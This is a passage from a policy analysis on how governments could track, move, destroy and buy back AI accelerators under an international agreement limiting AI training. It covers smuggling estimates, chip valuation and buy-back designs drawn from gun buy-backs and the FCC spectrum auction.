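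Avellar and Grunewald suggest a spot check for chips that stay with their owners. An official picks serial numbers at random and gives the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby government office. An owner who has secretly sold a chip abroad would struggle to get it back in time. They argue that the disruption would be small because data centres already replace failed chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 processors.

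### Moving the chips

Before its machines leave, the laboratory has to secure the data on them. An accelerator's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the models and research files are mostly on the servers' storage drives. Staff could remove or erase these drives while an official watched and recorded each drive's serial number. Article V does not cover this step. If the staff miss a drive, confidential data may leave with the hardware. Erasing the drives may also destroy evidence of a banned training run, so inspectors would need to see the usage logs first.

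Under the draft, the national government would give the technical body at least 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for its approval. Inspectors could watch the move, and the technical body could require chain-of-custody records, which show who was responsible for the chips at each stage. In practice, the laboratory, the carrier and the receiving site would each sign for the same list of serial numbers, and an inspector would seal the crates.

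The main danger is that someone removes or swaps chips in transit. Electronic tracking would not help much. The most promising method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal from a known server, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that this works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network. Shipments therefore need escorts and seals.

The weight of older equipment is manageable. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so the laboratory's eight servers would weigh about a tonne and 1,000 H100s about 16 tonnes, less than one large lorry can carry. Newer equipment is harder to move. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 chips in a single liquid-cooled rack that weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws roughly 120 kilowatts. One such rack has a capacity of about 180 H100-equivalents, 11 times the draft's limit. Technicians have to drain and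 disconnect the cooling pipes before moving it, and the building that receives it needs a strong floor, liquid cooling and enough power. Many older data centres were not built for such racks.

A lack of space and power at the receiving sites is likely to slow the programme more than transport. Under the draft, clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move, as would larger ones whose sites could not be made secure. Scher and colleagues think that authorities could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but that gathering the chips could take longer because governments might have to build more data-centre capacity first.

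Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many chips would have to move. As an illustration, suppose a tenth of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents with smaller or unknown owners had to. These 336,000 H100-equivalents would need 336 megawatts at about one kilowatt each, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. They would need about 470 megawatts under Epoch AI's rule that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, which is 700 watts for an H100. The new sites would need this power even though the old sites would have power to spare.

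Chips with nowhere to operate could be kept in storage, where they would use no power but would need guards and regular counts. Avellar and Grunewald write that even a small programme for receiving chips at US embassies would require secure rooms, standard procedures, and staff who can identify chips and spot replicas or swapped serial numbers. They suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

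The United States would also be short of staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the country's chip export controls, has outdated technology and too little money, and Avellar and Grunewald do not think the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would fully close the gap. They propose that private auditors accredited by the bureau do some of the checking, though no accreditation system exists yet. The draft agreement would also require technicians to install cameras and limit network links at the sites that stayed open, at the same time as others dismantled the smaller ones.

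### Destroying the chips or using them again

Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips on their own. An official oversees the work, uses an approved method and files a destruction certificate. Scher and colleagues leave the methods to an annex they have not written. Even without a buy-back, a stock of 10 million chips with a failure rate of 0.45% a year would produce 45,000 broken chips annually, or more than 120 a day.

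A certificate of destruction means little unless the official identified each chip before it was shredded, because nobody can read a serial number from the fragments. The official can check a working chip's identity by switching it on. This is often impossible with a broken chip, so a seller could more easily hand in a replica and keep the original for repair. Paying less for broken chips, as Scher and colleagues suggest, reduces the profit from this swap but does not eliminate it.

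Some parts of a broken chip may still be valuable. The most important is the high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. An H100 has 80 GB of it, sealed in the same package as the processor. Separating the two without damage is difficult, but if someone managed it, the memory could go into new accelerators outside the monitored supply chain. The draft therefore forbids anyone to salvage or resell components from these chips unless the technical body expressly authorises it.

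An outright ban on salvage would be simpler to enforce. Authorised recovery could supply memory for monitored data centres and reduce the programme's cost, but it would also give inspectors another stock of valuable parts to count. The ban appears to cover only the AI chips, so a buyer could still sell the ordinary processors, drives and power supplies from the same servers.

Inspectors need to check a destroyed chip only once, but they have to monitor a chip in use for as long as the agreement lasts. Scher and colleagues accept the longer monitoring so that existing AI services can continue, although they concede that working chips make it easier for a country to break out of the agreement.

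Sealed storage falls between the two. The draft already requires owners to power off hardware when inspectors cannot tell what it is doing, and inspectors keep checking that it stays off. Stored chips could return to service if the rules changed, but a government that left the agreement could also seize them.

### When the count is wrong

Two rival governments might agree that each will destroy most of its chips. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has been shredded, but they cannot confirm what share of a country's chips has been destroyed unless they know how many it had. Small errors in that total matter more when the share to be destroyed is larger.

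Suppose a country has a million chips and may keep 100,000 (10%). If inspectors miss 50,000 (5%) and the country also keeps its full allowance, it ends up with 150,000, which is 15% of the original stock and 50% more than the agreement allows. If the allowance were instead 10% of the chips counted, the country would end up with 145,000. The table shows the result for other cuts, with the same 5% uncounted.

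| Share to be removed | Intended remainder | Actual remainder | Excess over intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 500% |

To keep the excess below a tenth when removing 90% of the chips, inspectors would have to miss less than 1% of them. Public estimates are far less accurate than this. SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's figures for Huawei's chip production in 2025, for example, differ by 50%. Intelligence agencies may do better, especially if both governments open their records, but each government would have reasons to distrust the other's documents.

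Even a good estimate of sales would not show inspectors where every chip is, and they would miss some if they visited only working data centres. According to Epoch AI, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were in operation. The rest would have been in places such as server factories, warehouses and unfinished data centres, where they drew little or no power.

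The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 300,000. If these were all in one place and ran at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than an hour. They would be much less dangerous if they were scattered among thousands of owners, so inspectors need to know how the missing chips are distributed as well as how many there are.

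Governments may also hide chips. Barnett expects that some states might stockpile chips if they saw a ban coming, and some might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A state that had hidden nothing would then struggle to prove it. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because they relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities. The inspectors' agency later began to assess each country as a whole, using a broader range of information. Chip inspectors would have to do the same, because even a perfect count of the chips at declared sites would not reveal chips held elsewhere.

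### Smuggled chips and amnesties

Smuggled chips are the largest known gap in the records. Epoch AI estimates that, despite US export controls, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate chip smuggling into China. One started with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing outside China, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and how much each sold. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, which is fairly close for an illegal trade. The range remains wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI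 allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

Other estimates are compatible with this one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, but considered anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found direct evidence that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the documents.

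An agreement based on recorded ownership would leave far more chips than intended if it missed the smuggled ones. Chinese customers had about 1.12 million H100-equivalents on record at the end of 2025, so a 90% cut would leave 112,000. If the agreement missed all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, 772,000 would remain, nearly seven times the intended number. If only 290,000 had been smuggled, which is the low estimate, the total remaining would still be more than three times the intended number.

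An amnesty might bring in some smuggled chips. The government would promise not to prosecute people who handed them in by a certain date, and might pay them too. It could choose not to ask where the chips came from, as some gun buy-backs do. No government appears to have tried this with AI chips, so the case for it depends on what the holders stand to gain and lose.

Price is the first obstacle. Epoch AI suggests smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a government would have to offer roughly $47,000 to $62,000 to compete with the black market. Krueger likewise suggests paying well above the market price for hidden chips, but this would also invite fraud. Someone could buy chips legally for $31,000, pretend they were smuggled and sell them to the government at a profit. To prevent this, the government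 would need to accept only chips sold before the programme was announced, and check each serial number against sales records to confirm the chip had gone missing.

That check would also help investigators, because each serial number leads back to a first buyer and often to a distributor. Even a few surrendered chips could reveal a smuggling route. But this may also keep holders away, particularly if the amnesty protects them but not their suppliers. A government would have to decide in advance whether it cared more about collecting the chips or prosecuting the people who had moved them.

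The threat of punishment could make the offer more attractive. US prosecutors already seize smuggled hardware without paying for it. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in which, according to prosecutors, a fake property company helped send 400 A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The authorities stopped another shipment of 50 H200s, which the government wants to confiscate. Confiscating chips is cheaper than buying them, but it only works on chips that investigators find. A government might therefore offer an amnesty for a few months and then enforce the law more strictly.

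An American amnesty would mean less to owners inside China, where selling these chips is not illegal. If China joined an agreement, it could order its companies to declare smuggled chips along with the rest, and it could pay for them on the same terms. The companies might still fear that declaring the chips would expose their suppliers or bring American sanctions. Washington could address this by extending the amnesty to them. Payment would not bring in chips that the Chinese government wanted to keep secret.

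## What a used accelerator is worth

Any offer to buy these chips, whether made to a laboratory or a smuggler, needs a price. Used accelerators trade mostly in private, and the usual valuation methods can differ by a factor of two for the same chip. Valuations also change once a government announces its plans.

### Four measures of one H100

Suppose the university laboratory bought its 64 H100s at the start of 2025 for $31,000 each, and a government wants to buy them two years later.

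The easiest figure to check is purchase cost less depreciation, which appears in the owner's accounts. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years the owner expects to use it, usually five or six for AI servers at large technology companies. On a six-year schedule, each chip loses $5,167 a year and has a book value of about $20,700 after two years. On a five-year schedule, its book value after two years is $18,600. The owner chose the schedule when the chip was new, so neither figure reflects price changes since then.

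Resale price is what another buyer would pay today. Harrison puts used H100-class chips at $15,000 to $20,000 in *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*. She works for HOBI, which makes its money reselling old equipment, so this is a dealer's estimate.

Replacement cost is what the laboratory would pay for another H100. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a cloud company's price guide, found single cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July. New cards cost more than used ones because they have more years of use left and usually come with a warranty. An owner who needs to keep working will want at least the replacement cost, or the same computing time from somewhere else.

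The fourth measure is the present value of future earnings. It adds up what the chip would earn in each remaining year, after running costs, and counts later income for less than earlier income:

A used accelerator is worth the present value of the rental income it will earn over its remaining life, minus operating costs, plus the present value of what it can be sold for at the end: V = Σ (8,760 × u × pₜ − cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ + S / (1 + r)ᵀ, with the first term summed from t = 1 to T. Here u is the fraction of the year's 8,760 hours that the chip is rented, pₜ is the hourly rental price in year t, cₜ is the operating cost in that year, r is the annual discount rate, and S is the resale or scrap value after T years.

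T is the number of years the chip has left, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. u is the share of those hours in which a customer pays, pₜ is the hourly rent in year t, and cₜ is the operating cost. The discount rate r accounts for the delay in receiving the money and the risk of never receiving it. S is the scrap value at the end. The laboratory does not rent out its chips, but the rent is still roughly what it would have to pay for the same computing elsewhere.

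### A worked example

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly rents for 28 November 2026 of $2.95 for an H100 and $9.52 for a B200, which belongs to the Nvidia generation after the H100.

| Assumption | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent in the first year, per hour | $2.95 | $9.52 |
| Fall in rent each year after that | 30% | 30% |
| Share of hours rented | 70% | 70% |
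| Power draw, including cooling | 1.4 kW | 2.1 kW |
| Electricity per year, at 8 cents per kWh | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Staff, repairs and other running costs per year | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Scrap value | $1,000 | $2,000 |

The fall in rent comes from the H100 index in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. The index dropped from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, or about 30% a year. For the B200's power draw, the example uses the figure for the similar GB300. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 GB300s, or 2.1 kilowatts each. The electricity price, the share of hours rented, the other running costs and the scrap values are plausible guesses.

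One guide to the discount rate is the interest rate on loans secured by such chips. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, pays 7% on most of its debt, while buyers of its current bonds want 15–16%.

With three years left and a rate of 15%, the H100 earns $14,089 after costs in the first year, $8,663 in the second and $4,864 in the third:

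14,089 / 1.15 + 8,663 / 1.15² + (4,864 + 1,000) / 1.15³ ≈ $22,700.

The table repeats the calculation for other lifetimes and for the lower rate.

| Years left | H100 at 7% | H100 at 15% | B200 at 7% | B200 at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,100 | $13,100 | $50,800 | $47,300 |
| 3 | $25,500 | $22,700 | $99,500 | $88,100 |
| 5 | $27,300 | $23,900 | $115,700 | $99,800 |

The second and third years add a great deal to the value of an H100, but the fourth and fifth add less than $2,000 because by then the rent hardly covers the running costs. Raising the discount rate from 7% to 15% lowers the three-year value by about a tenth. Rents matter much more. If they stayed at $2.95 for five years, the H100 would be worth $47,700 at a 15% discount rate, twice the figure in the table.

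Even today's rent is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the middle advertised price was $3.53. At the 15% rate, an H100 with three years left would be worth $20,400 on the lower figure and $28,800 on the higher. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) cited an index in September that put the B200 at only $6.75 an hour, which would reduce its three-year value from $88,100 to $58,900.

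The B200 figures look too high next to its sale price. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of a trading platform, lists the chip at $43,860, about half of its three-year value. Most of the gap arises because rent covers much more than the chip. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion. At 480 chips per megawatt, that is $104,000 per chip, including the server, network, building and power equipment. The B200's price is 42% of this. If the chip earns 42% of the income, its three-year and five-year values fall to between $37,000 and $49,000, close to Stoa's figure.

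A buyer that takes only the chips leaves the owner with a building and possibly no replacements to put in it. Owners will prefer a price based on the chips' earnings to the resale price, partly because only the earnings figure covers this loss.

Prices in long contracts somewhat support the assumption that rents will fall by 30% a year. Cape Fear Advisors compared deals by length and found that contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt a year, while five-year contracts bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. That is about $9.50 an hour per chip for the short contracts and $2.30 to $4.45 for the five-year ones. If a chip's rent starts at $9.52 an hour and falls by 30% a year, and the chip is rented 70% of the time, it earns an average of $3.70 an hour over five years. This is within the range for five-year contracts, so companies that sign them seem to expect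 a similar decline.

### The dispute over lifetimes

In late 2025, investors began to argue about whether accelerators last five or six years. Michael Burry, who became famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused large technology companies of stretching their depreciation schedules to make profits look better. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Writing off a $31,000 chip over three years instead of six raises annual depreciation from $5,167 to $10,333 and lowers reported profit by the difference.

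If Burry is right, a government that paid book value would pay too much. On a three-year schedule, the laboratory's H100 would have a book value of $10,300 after two years, half the figure on a six-year schedule.

The research firm Alpine Macro replied that old chips still have plenty of uses. It pointed out that better software had made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as at launch, and that Google was running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. It also argued that inference often does not need the latest hardware, because an owner can use more chips instead of better ones. Chinese companies seem to have reasoned the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* describes how they rebuilt used A100s and H100s into cheap inference systems.

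*On GPU Depreciation*, by Ornn, a company that publishes prices for computing time, argues that chips lose value because better ones come out, and seldom because they break. Its evidence is that Microsoft's Azure cloud service kept several older Nvidia models for seven to nine years. But Ornn counts from each model's launch, so machines that Azure installed later served for less time. Azure may also have kept old chips because they cost little to run once it had paid for them, which does not mean they would have sold for much.

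Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, an analysis by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, tests the argument about inference against the resale market. Kshirsagar accepts that old chips will find buyers. He doubts they will fetch enough to justify a five- or six-year schedule, and sets three conditions:

- Buyers of used chips must be numerous enough to absorb the supply. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year, and the market for old chips was a fraction of that size. Many of those with the buildings to house used chips were also likely sellers.
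- New chips must not arrive faster than the market can absorb old ones. Each generation also does more work per watt, so an owner who is short of power has a reason to replace working chips.
- Rents must show strong demand. In December 2025, H100s rented for about $2.10 an hour and A100s for $1.35, which Kshirsagar took to be running costs plus a small margin.

The third condition looks much better a year later, with H100 rents about 40% higher. Kshirsagar may also have overestimated running costs, which come to about 65 cents per rented hour on the assumptions above. Even a rent of $2.10 therefore left a fair margin, though perhaps not enough to recover the price of the chip.

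His point about power is stronger. An H100 at $2.95 an hour earns $2.11 for each kilowatt-hour it draws, and a B200 at $9.52 an hour earns $4.53. An owner who cannot get more electricity could double a building's income by replacing its H100s with B200s.

The condition about the number of buyers has not really been tested yet. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, citing the company's filings. Chips from that quarter will reach the used market in several years, in far greater numbers than the A100s and H100s on sale now.

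### Prices in 2026

Old chips became more valuable during 2026, contrary to most analysts' expectations. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. In September, *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026), published on a Russian technology site, reported that B200s were selling for more than at their launch a year before.

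Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised rents for chips in three age groups. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median rent for chips from 2020–2023, including the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Age eventually reduces the rent, but during a shortage this may take longer than a three-year schedule allows.

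A shortage of memory accounts for part of the increase. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were four to five times as high in early 2026 as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned new installations. With fewer new chips in service, customers bid up the rent of old ones. IntuitionLabs puts high-bandwidth memory at 30–40% of the cost of building an accelerator, up from under 20% two generations earlier. A government that bought at 2026 prices would partly be paying for scarce memory, and the chips could lose value quickly if memory makers caught up with demand.

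Sale prices are harder to establish than rents. In April, *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), a market report from the dealer Standard Mobile Company, quoted $2,800 to $4,500 for a used A100. Stoa shows $9,490 for the 80 GB version, and $25,860 for an H100, well above HOBI's range. Differences in memory, condition and location may explain some of the gap, and Stoa labels its pricing tool's quotes as illustrative. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns that the available figures are not independently observed sales and should not be used to draw conclusions about the whole market.

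Better data may come from new resale marketplaces. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that one opened in July and had received requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. A government planning a buy-back could require such marketplaces to report completed sales for a year before it set its prices.

By late November the shortage may have been easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that start-ups were quietly trying to rent out spare capacity. EconoTimes' figures for the same period are mixed, with the B300 down 5.7% in a week and the H200 up 14.7%.

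### How the programme changes the price

A government cannot simply pay the current market price, because its own policies would change that price. A ban on large training runs would remove one source of demand, freeing chips for inference and lowering rents. This would affect older chips too, since SemiAnalysis finds that H100s can still be the best value for training. A recent case suggests that rents respond quickly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut the rent on its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 an hour to about $11 as Anthropic handed back chips it had been renting.

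A halt to chip production would instead raise the value of used chips. Rents normally fall because better chips keep arriving, and owners retire old chips to make room for them. Without new chips, neither would happen. China provides a small-scale example. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, after the authorities cut off supplies. If such a server held the usual eight chips, that is about $10,000 each, close to what an A100 cost when new.

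The next table applies both policies to the H100 at a discount rate of 15%. It assumes that a training ban would halve the rent. Nobody seems to have estimated the actual effect, which would depend on how much computing capacity the ban freed and how fast demand for inference was growing.

| Policy | First-year rent | Later rents | Years left | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2.95 | Fall 30% a year | 3 | $22,700 |
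| Training ban | $1.48 | Fall 30% a year | 3 | $7,100 |
| Production halt | $2.95 | Stay level | 5 | $47,700 |
| Both | $1.48 | Stay level | 5 | $17,400 |

Halving the rent cuts a chip's value by more than two-thirds, because the running costs stay the same. Halting production more than doubles the value. The cost of a buy-back could therefore depend heavily on whether a government halts production or restricts training first. If it halted production first and bought chips before restricting their use, it would buy when prices were highest. If it restricted training first, it would pay much less, but owners would complain that it had destroyed the value of their property before making an offer.

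Announcing a buy-back offer also sets a floor under prices. Suppose a training ban had reduced the price of an H100 to $7,100, and the government then promised to buy it for $20,000 in a year. A trader who required a 15% return could pay $17,400 today, even without renting the chip out, so no owner would sell for $7,100.

A floor could also draw more chips into the programme. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk*, Huang argued in October 2026 that Nvidia's chips could serve as collateral for debt. Lenders would have more reason to accept the chips as collateral if a government had promised to buy them, and companies could use the loans to order more. Applying the same cutoff to all chips as to smuggled ones, so that only those sold before the announcement qualify, would prevent this.

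### Which date and which policy

The valuation date can make a large difference even without a change in policy. The H100 rent in 정's report rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026. On the assumptions above, that increase raised the chip's three-year value by 31%, from $19,900 to $26,100. An average price over six or twelve months would be fairer than the price on any one day, and harder for owners to manipulate.

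The averaging period should end before the government announces its plans or credible reports of them leak, since either would affect prices. But that average may be out of date by the time officials collect the chips, up to two years later under the timetable in Scher and colleagues' draft. The government could publish a schedule that lowers the price each month, which would also encourage owners to sell early. However, if a production halt had made chips scarcer in the meantime, few owners would sell voluntarily at the old price.

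Who bears the loss from the training ban depends on whether officials account for the ban when they value the chip. If they value an H100 as though the ban did not exist, they pay $22,700 and taxpayers bear the loss, whereas if they value it under the ban, they pay $7,100 and the owner loses $15,600. Economics cannot settle which valuation is right, and the answer may depend on whether the law treats the ban as a regulation or as a taking of property. A voluntary offer must at least match the value of what the owner could earn by refusing, for example by continuing to rent out the chip for inference in a monitored facility.

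There is a good case for setting the price as if production had not been halted. The halt adds $25,000 to the value of an H100 entirely because of the government's own policy, and the owner did nothing to earn it. A voluntary programme might still have to pay some of that increase, because owners who sell would give up the higher rents the halt creates.

### What it would cost to buy the chips

The total depends on how many chips there are. Epoch AI put the stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it has grown quickly since. At $89 billion a quarter, Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the first 11 months of 2026 would be about $326 billion. That would buy 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents at $20,000 to $27,000 each, which is roughly what Stoa's prices for the B200 and GB200 imply. If Nvidia supplied two-thirds of the market, other makers added 6 to 8 million. The stock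 would then be 38 to 45 million, and the estimates below use 40 million.

Small clusters (those under 1,000 H100-equivalents) are even harder to count. By Kokotajlo's figure of 99% in large data centres, they would hold at most 1% of the total, or 400,000 H100-equivalents. But smaller or unknown owners held about 17% of the 2025 stock. If a little under a third of that share were in small clusters, they would hold 5% of the total, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

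The three prices are the value of an H100's earnings after a training ban, the midpoint of HOBI's resale range, and the midpoint of Spheron's range for new cards.

| Price per H100-equivalent | All chips (40 million) | Small clusters (400,000) | Small clusters (2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | $280 billion | $2.8 billion | $14 billion |
| $17,500 | $700 billion | $7 billion | $35 billion |
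| $30,000 | $1.2 trillion | $12 billion | $60 billion |

Buying all the accelerators at the resale price would cost as much as two years of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the mid-2026 rate. Buying only those in small clusters would cost $7 billion to $35 billion, which a large government could afford. The $7 billion figure is less than the $9 billion approved for US spy agencies' chips.

These figures apply one price to all kinds of hardware. Small owners probably have more old chips, which can cost more for the same capacity. An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed, so at Stoa's price of $9,490, A100s cost about $30,000 per H100-equivalent. The estimates also leave out transport, inspection and any premium for smuggled chips.

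The resale price is a weak basis for valuing the whole stock of chips, because so few are resold. Standard Mobile Company estimates that upgrades in 2025 and 2026 displaced used accelerators worth $4.2 billion, which is 0.6% of $700 billion. A buyer that wanted every chip would soon run out of owners willing to sell at the resale price.

Large companies would also ask for more than the price of their chips, because many of their data centres would have little other use without the chips. At about one kilowatt each, 40 million H100-equivalents need 40 gigawatts of data centres. Building that much capacity would cost $2 trillion at Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt.

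If the government paid $17,500 for each H100-equivalent and earned $7,000 in rent by leasing it back, the net cost for 40 million would be $420 billion. The data centres would also stay in use, so their owners would have fewer losses to claim for.

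## Offers, auctions and compulsory purchase

Once a government knows roughly what the chips are worth, it has to choose how to buy them. It can publish prices and wait for owners to come forward, have owners bid against one another, or order them to sell. This choice affects which chips it collects and how much it pays.

### Price lists

A price list is simple to run. The government sets a price for each model, say $17,500 for an H100, and pays it to any eligible owner who delivers one. But owners know much more about their chips than the government does, and they will sell the ones worth less to them than the listed price.

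Suppose 48 of the university laboratory's 64 H100s work well and are worth $22,700 each to keep. Another eight run at three-quarters of normal speed because of faults, and the laboratory values them at $10,000 each. The last eight are dead. If the government offered a flat $17,500 per chip, the laboratory would sell the 16 worst chips for $280,000. The government would get the equivalent of six working H100s at almost $47,000 each, and the laboratory could still train models on the other 48.

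The government could pay for working capacity instead. Staff would run a standard set of calculations on each chip for several hours and measure its speed, memory and links. They would fix the power level so that owners could not speed up their chips for the test. At $17,500 per H100-equivalent, owners would receive $13,125 for a slow chip and only the reduced price for certified destruction for a dead one. The same six units of capacity would cost about $105,000. The laboratory would still keep its 48 good chips because they are worth more to it than $17,500 each. Testing therefore prevents the government from overpaying for bad chips, but getting the laboratory to give up its good ones would take a higher price or a change in the law.

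Paying by capacity also makes the offer less attractive to owners of older models. An A100 has a third of an H100's speed, so its owner would receive about $5,800, well below Stoa's price of $9,490. A government that cared mostly about large training runs might accept this, since its money would go to faster chips. Otherwise it would need a separate rate for each generation.

Owners have less choice when a ban accompanies the offer, as in two national gun buy-backs. Australia banned self-loading rifles, and self-loading and pump-action shotguns, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) describes how officials compiled a price list from magazine advertisements, importers' recommended prices and talks with leading dealers. New Zealand did much the same after the Christchurch mosque attacks of March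 2019. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), the accounting firm KPMG priced each model at its market value just before that month. Owners received 95%, 70% or 25% of this price, depending on the gun's condition.

| | Australia, 1996–97 | New Zealand, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns on the price list | About 340 at first | 314, later 454 |
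| Guns handed in or modified | About 640,000 | 61,332 |
| Compensation to owners | A$304 million | About NZ$120 million (forecast) |
| Administration | A$57 million | Up to NZ$35 million |
| Estimated number of banned guns | About 1.5 million | 55,000 to 240,000 |

Nobody knows what share of the banned guns either country collected. If the Australian estimate was right, owners handed in about 43%, but officials had added up state figures they knew to be uncertain. The New Zealand estimates imply anything from a quarter to all of the guns. Police there had proper records of only one group, about 15,000 military-style semi-automatics, and by February 2020 they had collected or otherwise accounted for 95% of these. The records probably helped, because owners knew the police could check. Sales records could help in the same way with many chips, but smuggled chips are more like New Zealand's unrecorded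 guns.

New Zealand's results also suggest that a ban can stop owners from selling only their worst items. Assessors rated 58% of the guns as new or nearly new and only 2% as poor. Generous assessments may explain some of this, but owners could not legally keep their good guns without modifying them or getting a special permit.

Both price lists needed changes after publication. Australian states suggested about 200 more models, and New Zealand police raised 273 payments after owners had handed in their guns. Australian officials had not expected people to bring in spare parts or weapons that were already illegal. One Tasmanian dealer claimed about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts, and the Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon. The original law did not cover payments for these illegal weapons, so parliament had to pass another. The designers of a chip programme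 should decide in advance whether it will pay for loose memory, circuit boards and test versions of chips.

New Zealand let owners of unusual guns apply to a panel of valuers, for a fee of NZ$138, if they believed a gun was worth at least 30% more than its listed price. A similar panel could value chips that companies design for their own use and rarely sell. The price list for other chips would be shorter than the one for guns but harder to keep current. A gun's price changes little in six months, whereas the three-year value of an H100 rose by 31% in one month of 2026. Owners would sell when the list price was above the market price and wait when it was below.

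### The broadcast incentive auction

An auction lets the buyer discover the price instead of guessing it. The largest precedent is the broadcast incentive auction of 2016–2017, in which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paid television stations to give up frequencies that mobile phone companies wanted. Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov, who all worked on the auction, explain the FCC's initial problem in *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction* (2017). Mobile companies needed a continuous block of spectrum. Because policymakers had rejected compulsory purchase, the FCC would have needed every station in the block to agree, and any of them could have held out for a huge sum.

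Congress instead allowed the FCC to move stations to other channels. The FCC could then pay a station on channel 20 to close and move the station on channel 48 into the gap. Stations that had each been irreplaceable now had to compete. The auction worked as follows:

1. The FCC set a target for the amount of spectrum to clear.
2. It offered each station an opening price. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, give the formula, which multiplied a common base price by a figure for each station. The figure rose with the population the station reached and the number of conflicts its signal caused with other stations. The highest possible opening offer was $900 million.
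3. Each station accepted its price or left the auction. A station that left stayed on the air, possibly on a different channel.
4. Software checked whether the FCC could still find a channel for each remaining station. If it could not, as *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017) explains, that station's price stopped falling and the station became a provisional seller.
5. The FCC lowered the price for the others and repeated the process.
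6. Mobile companies then bid for the cleared spectrum. If their bids did not cover the cost, the FCC chose a smaller target and resumed both auctions.

It took four stages to find a target that the mobile companies would pay for.

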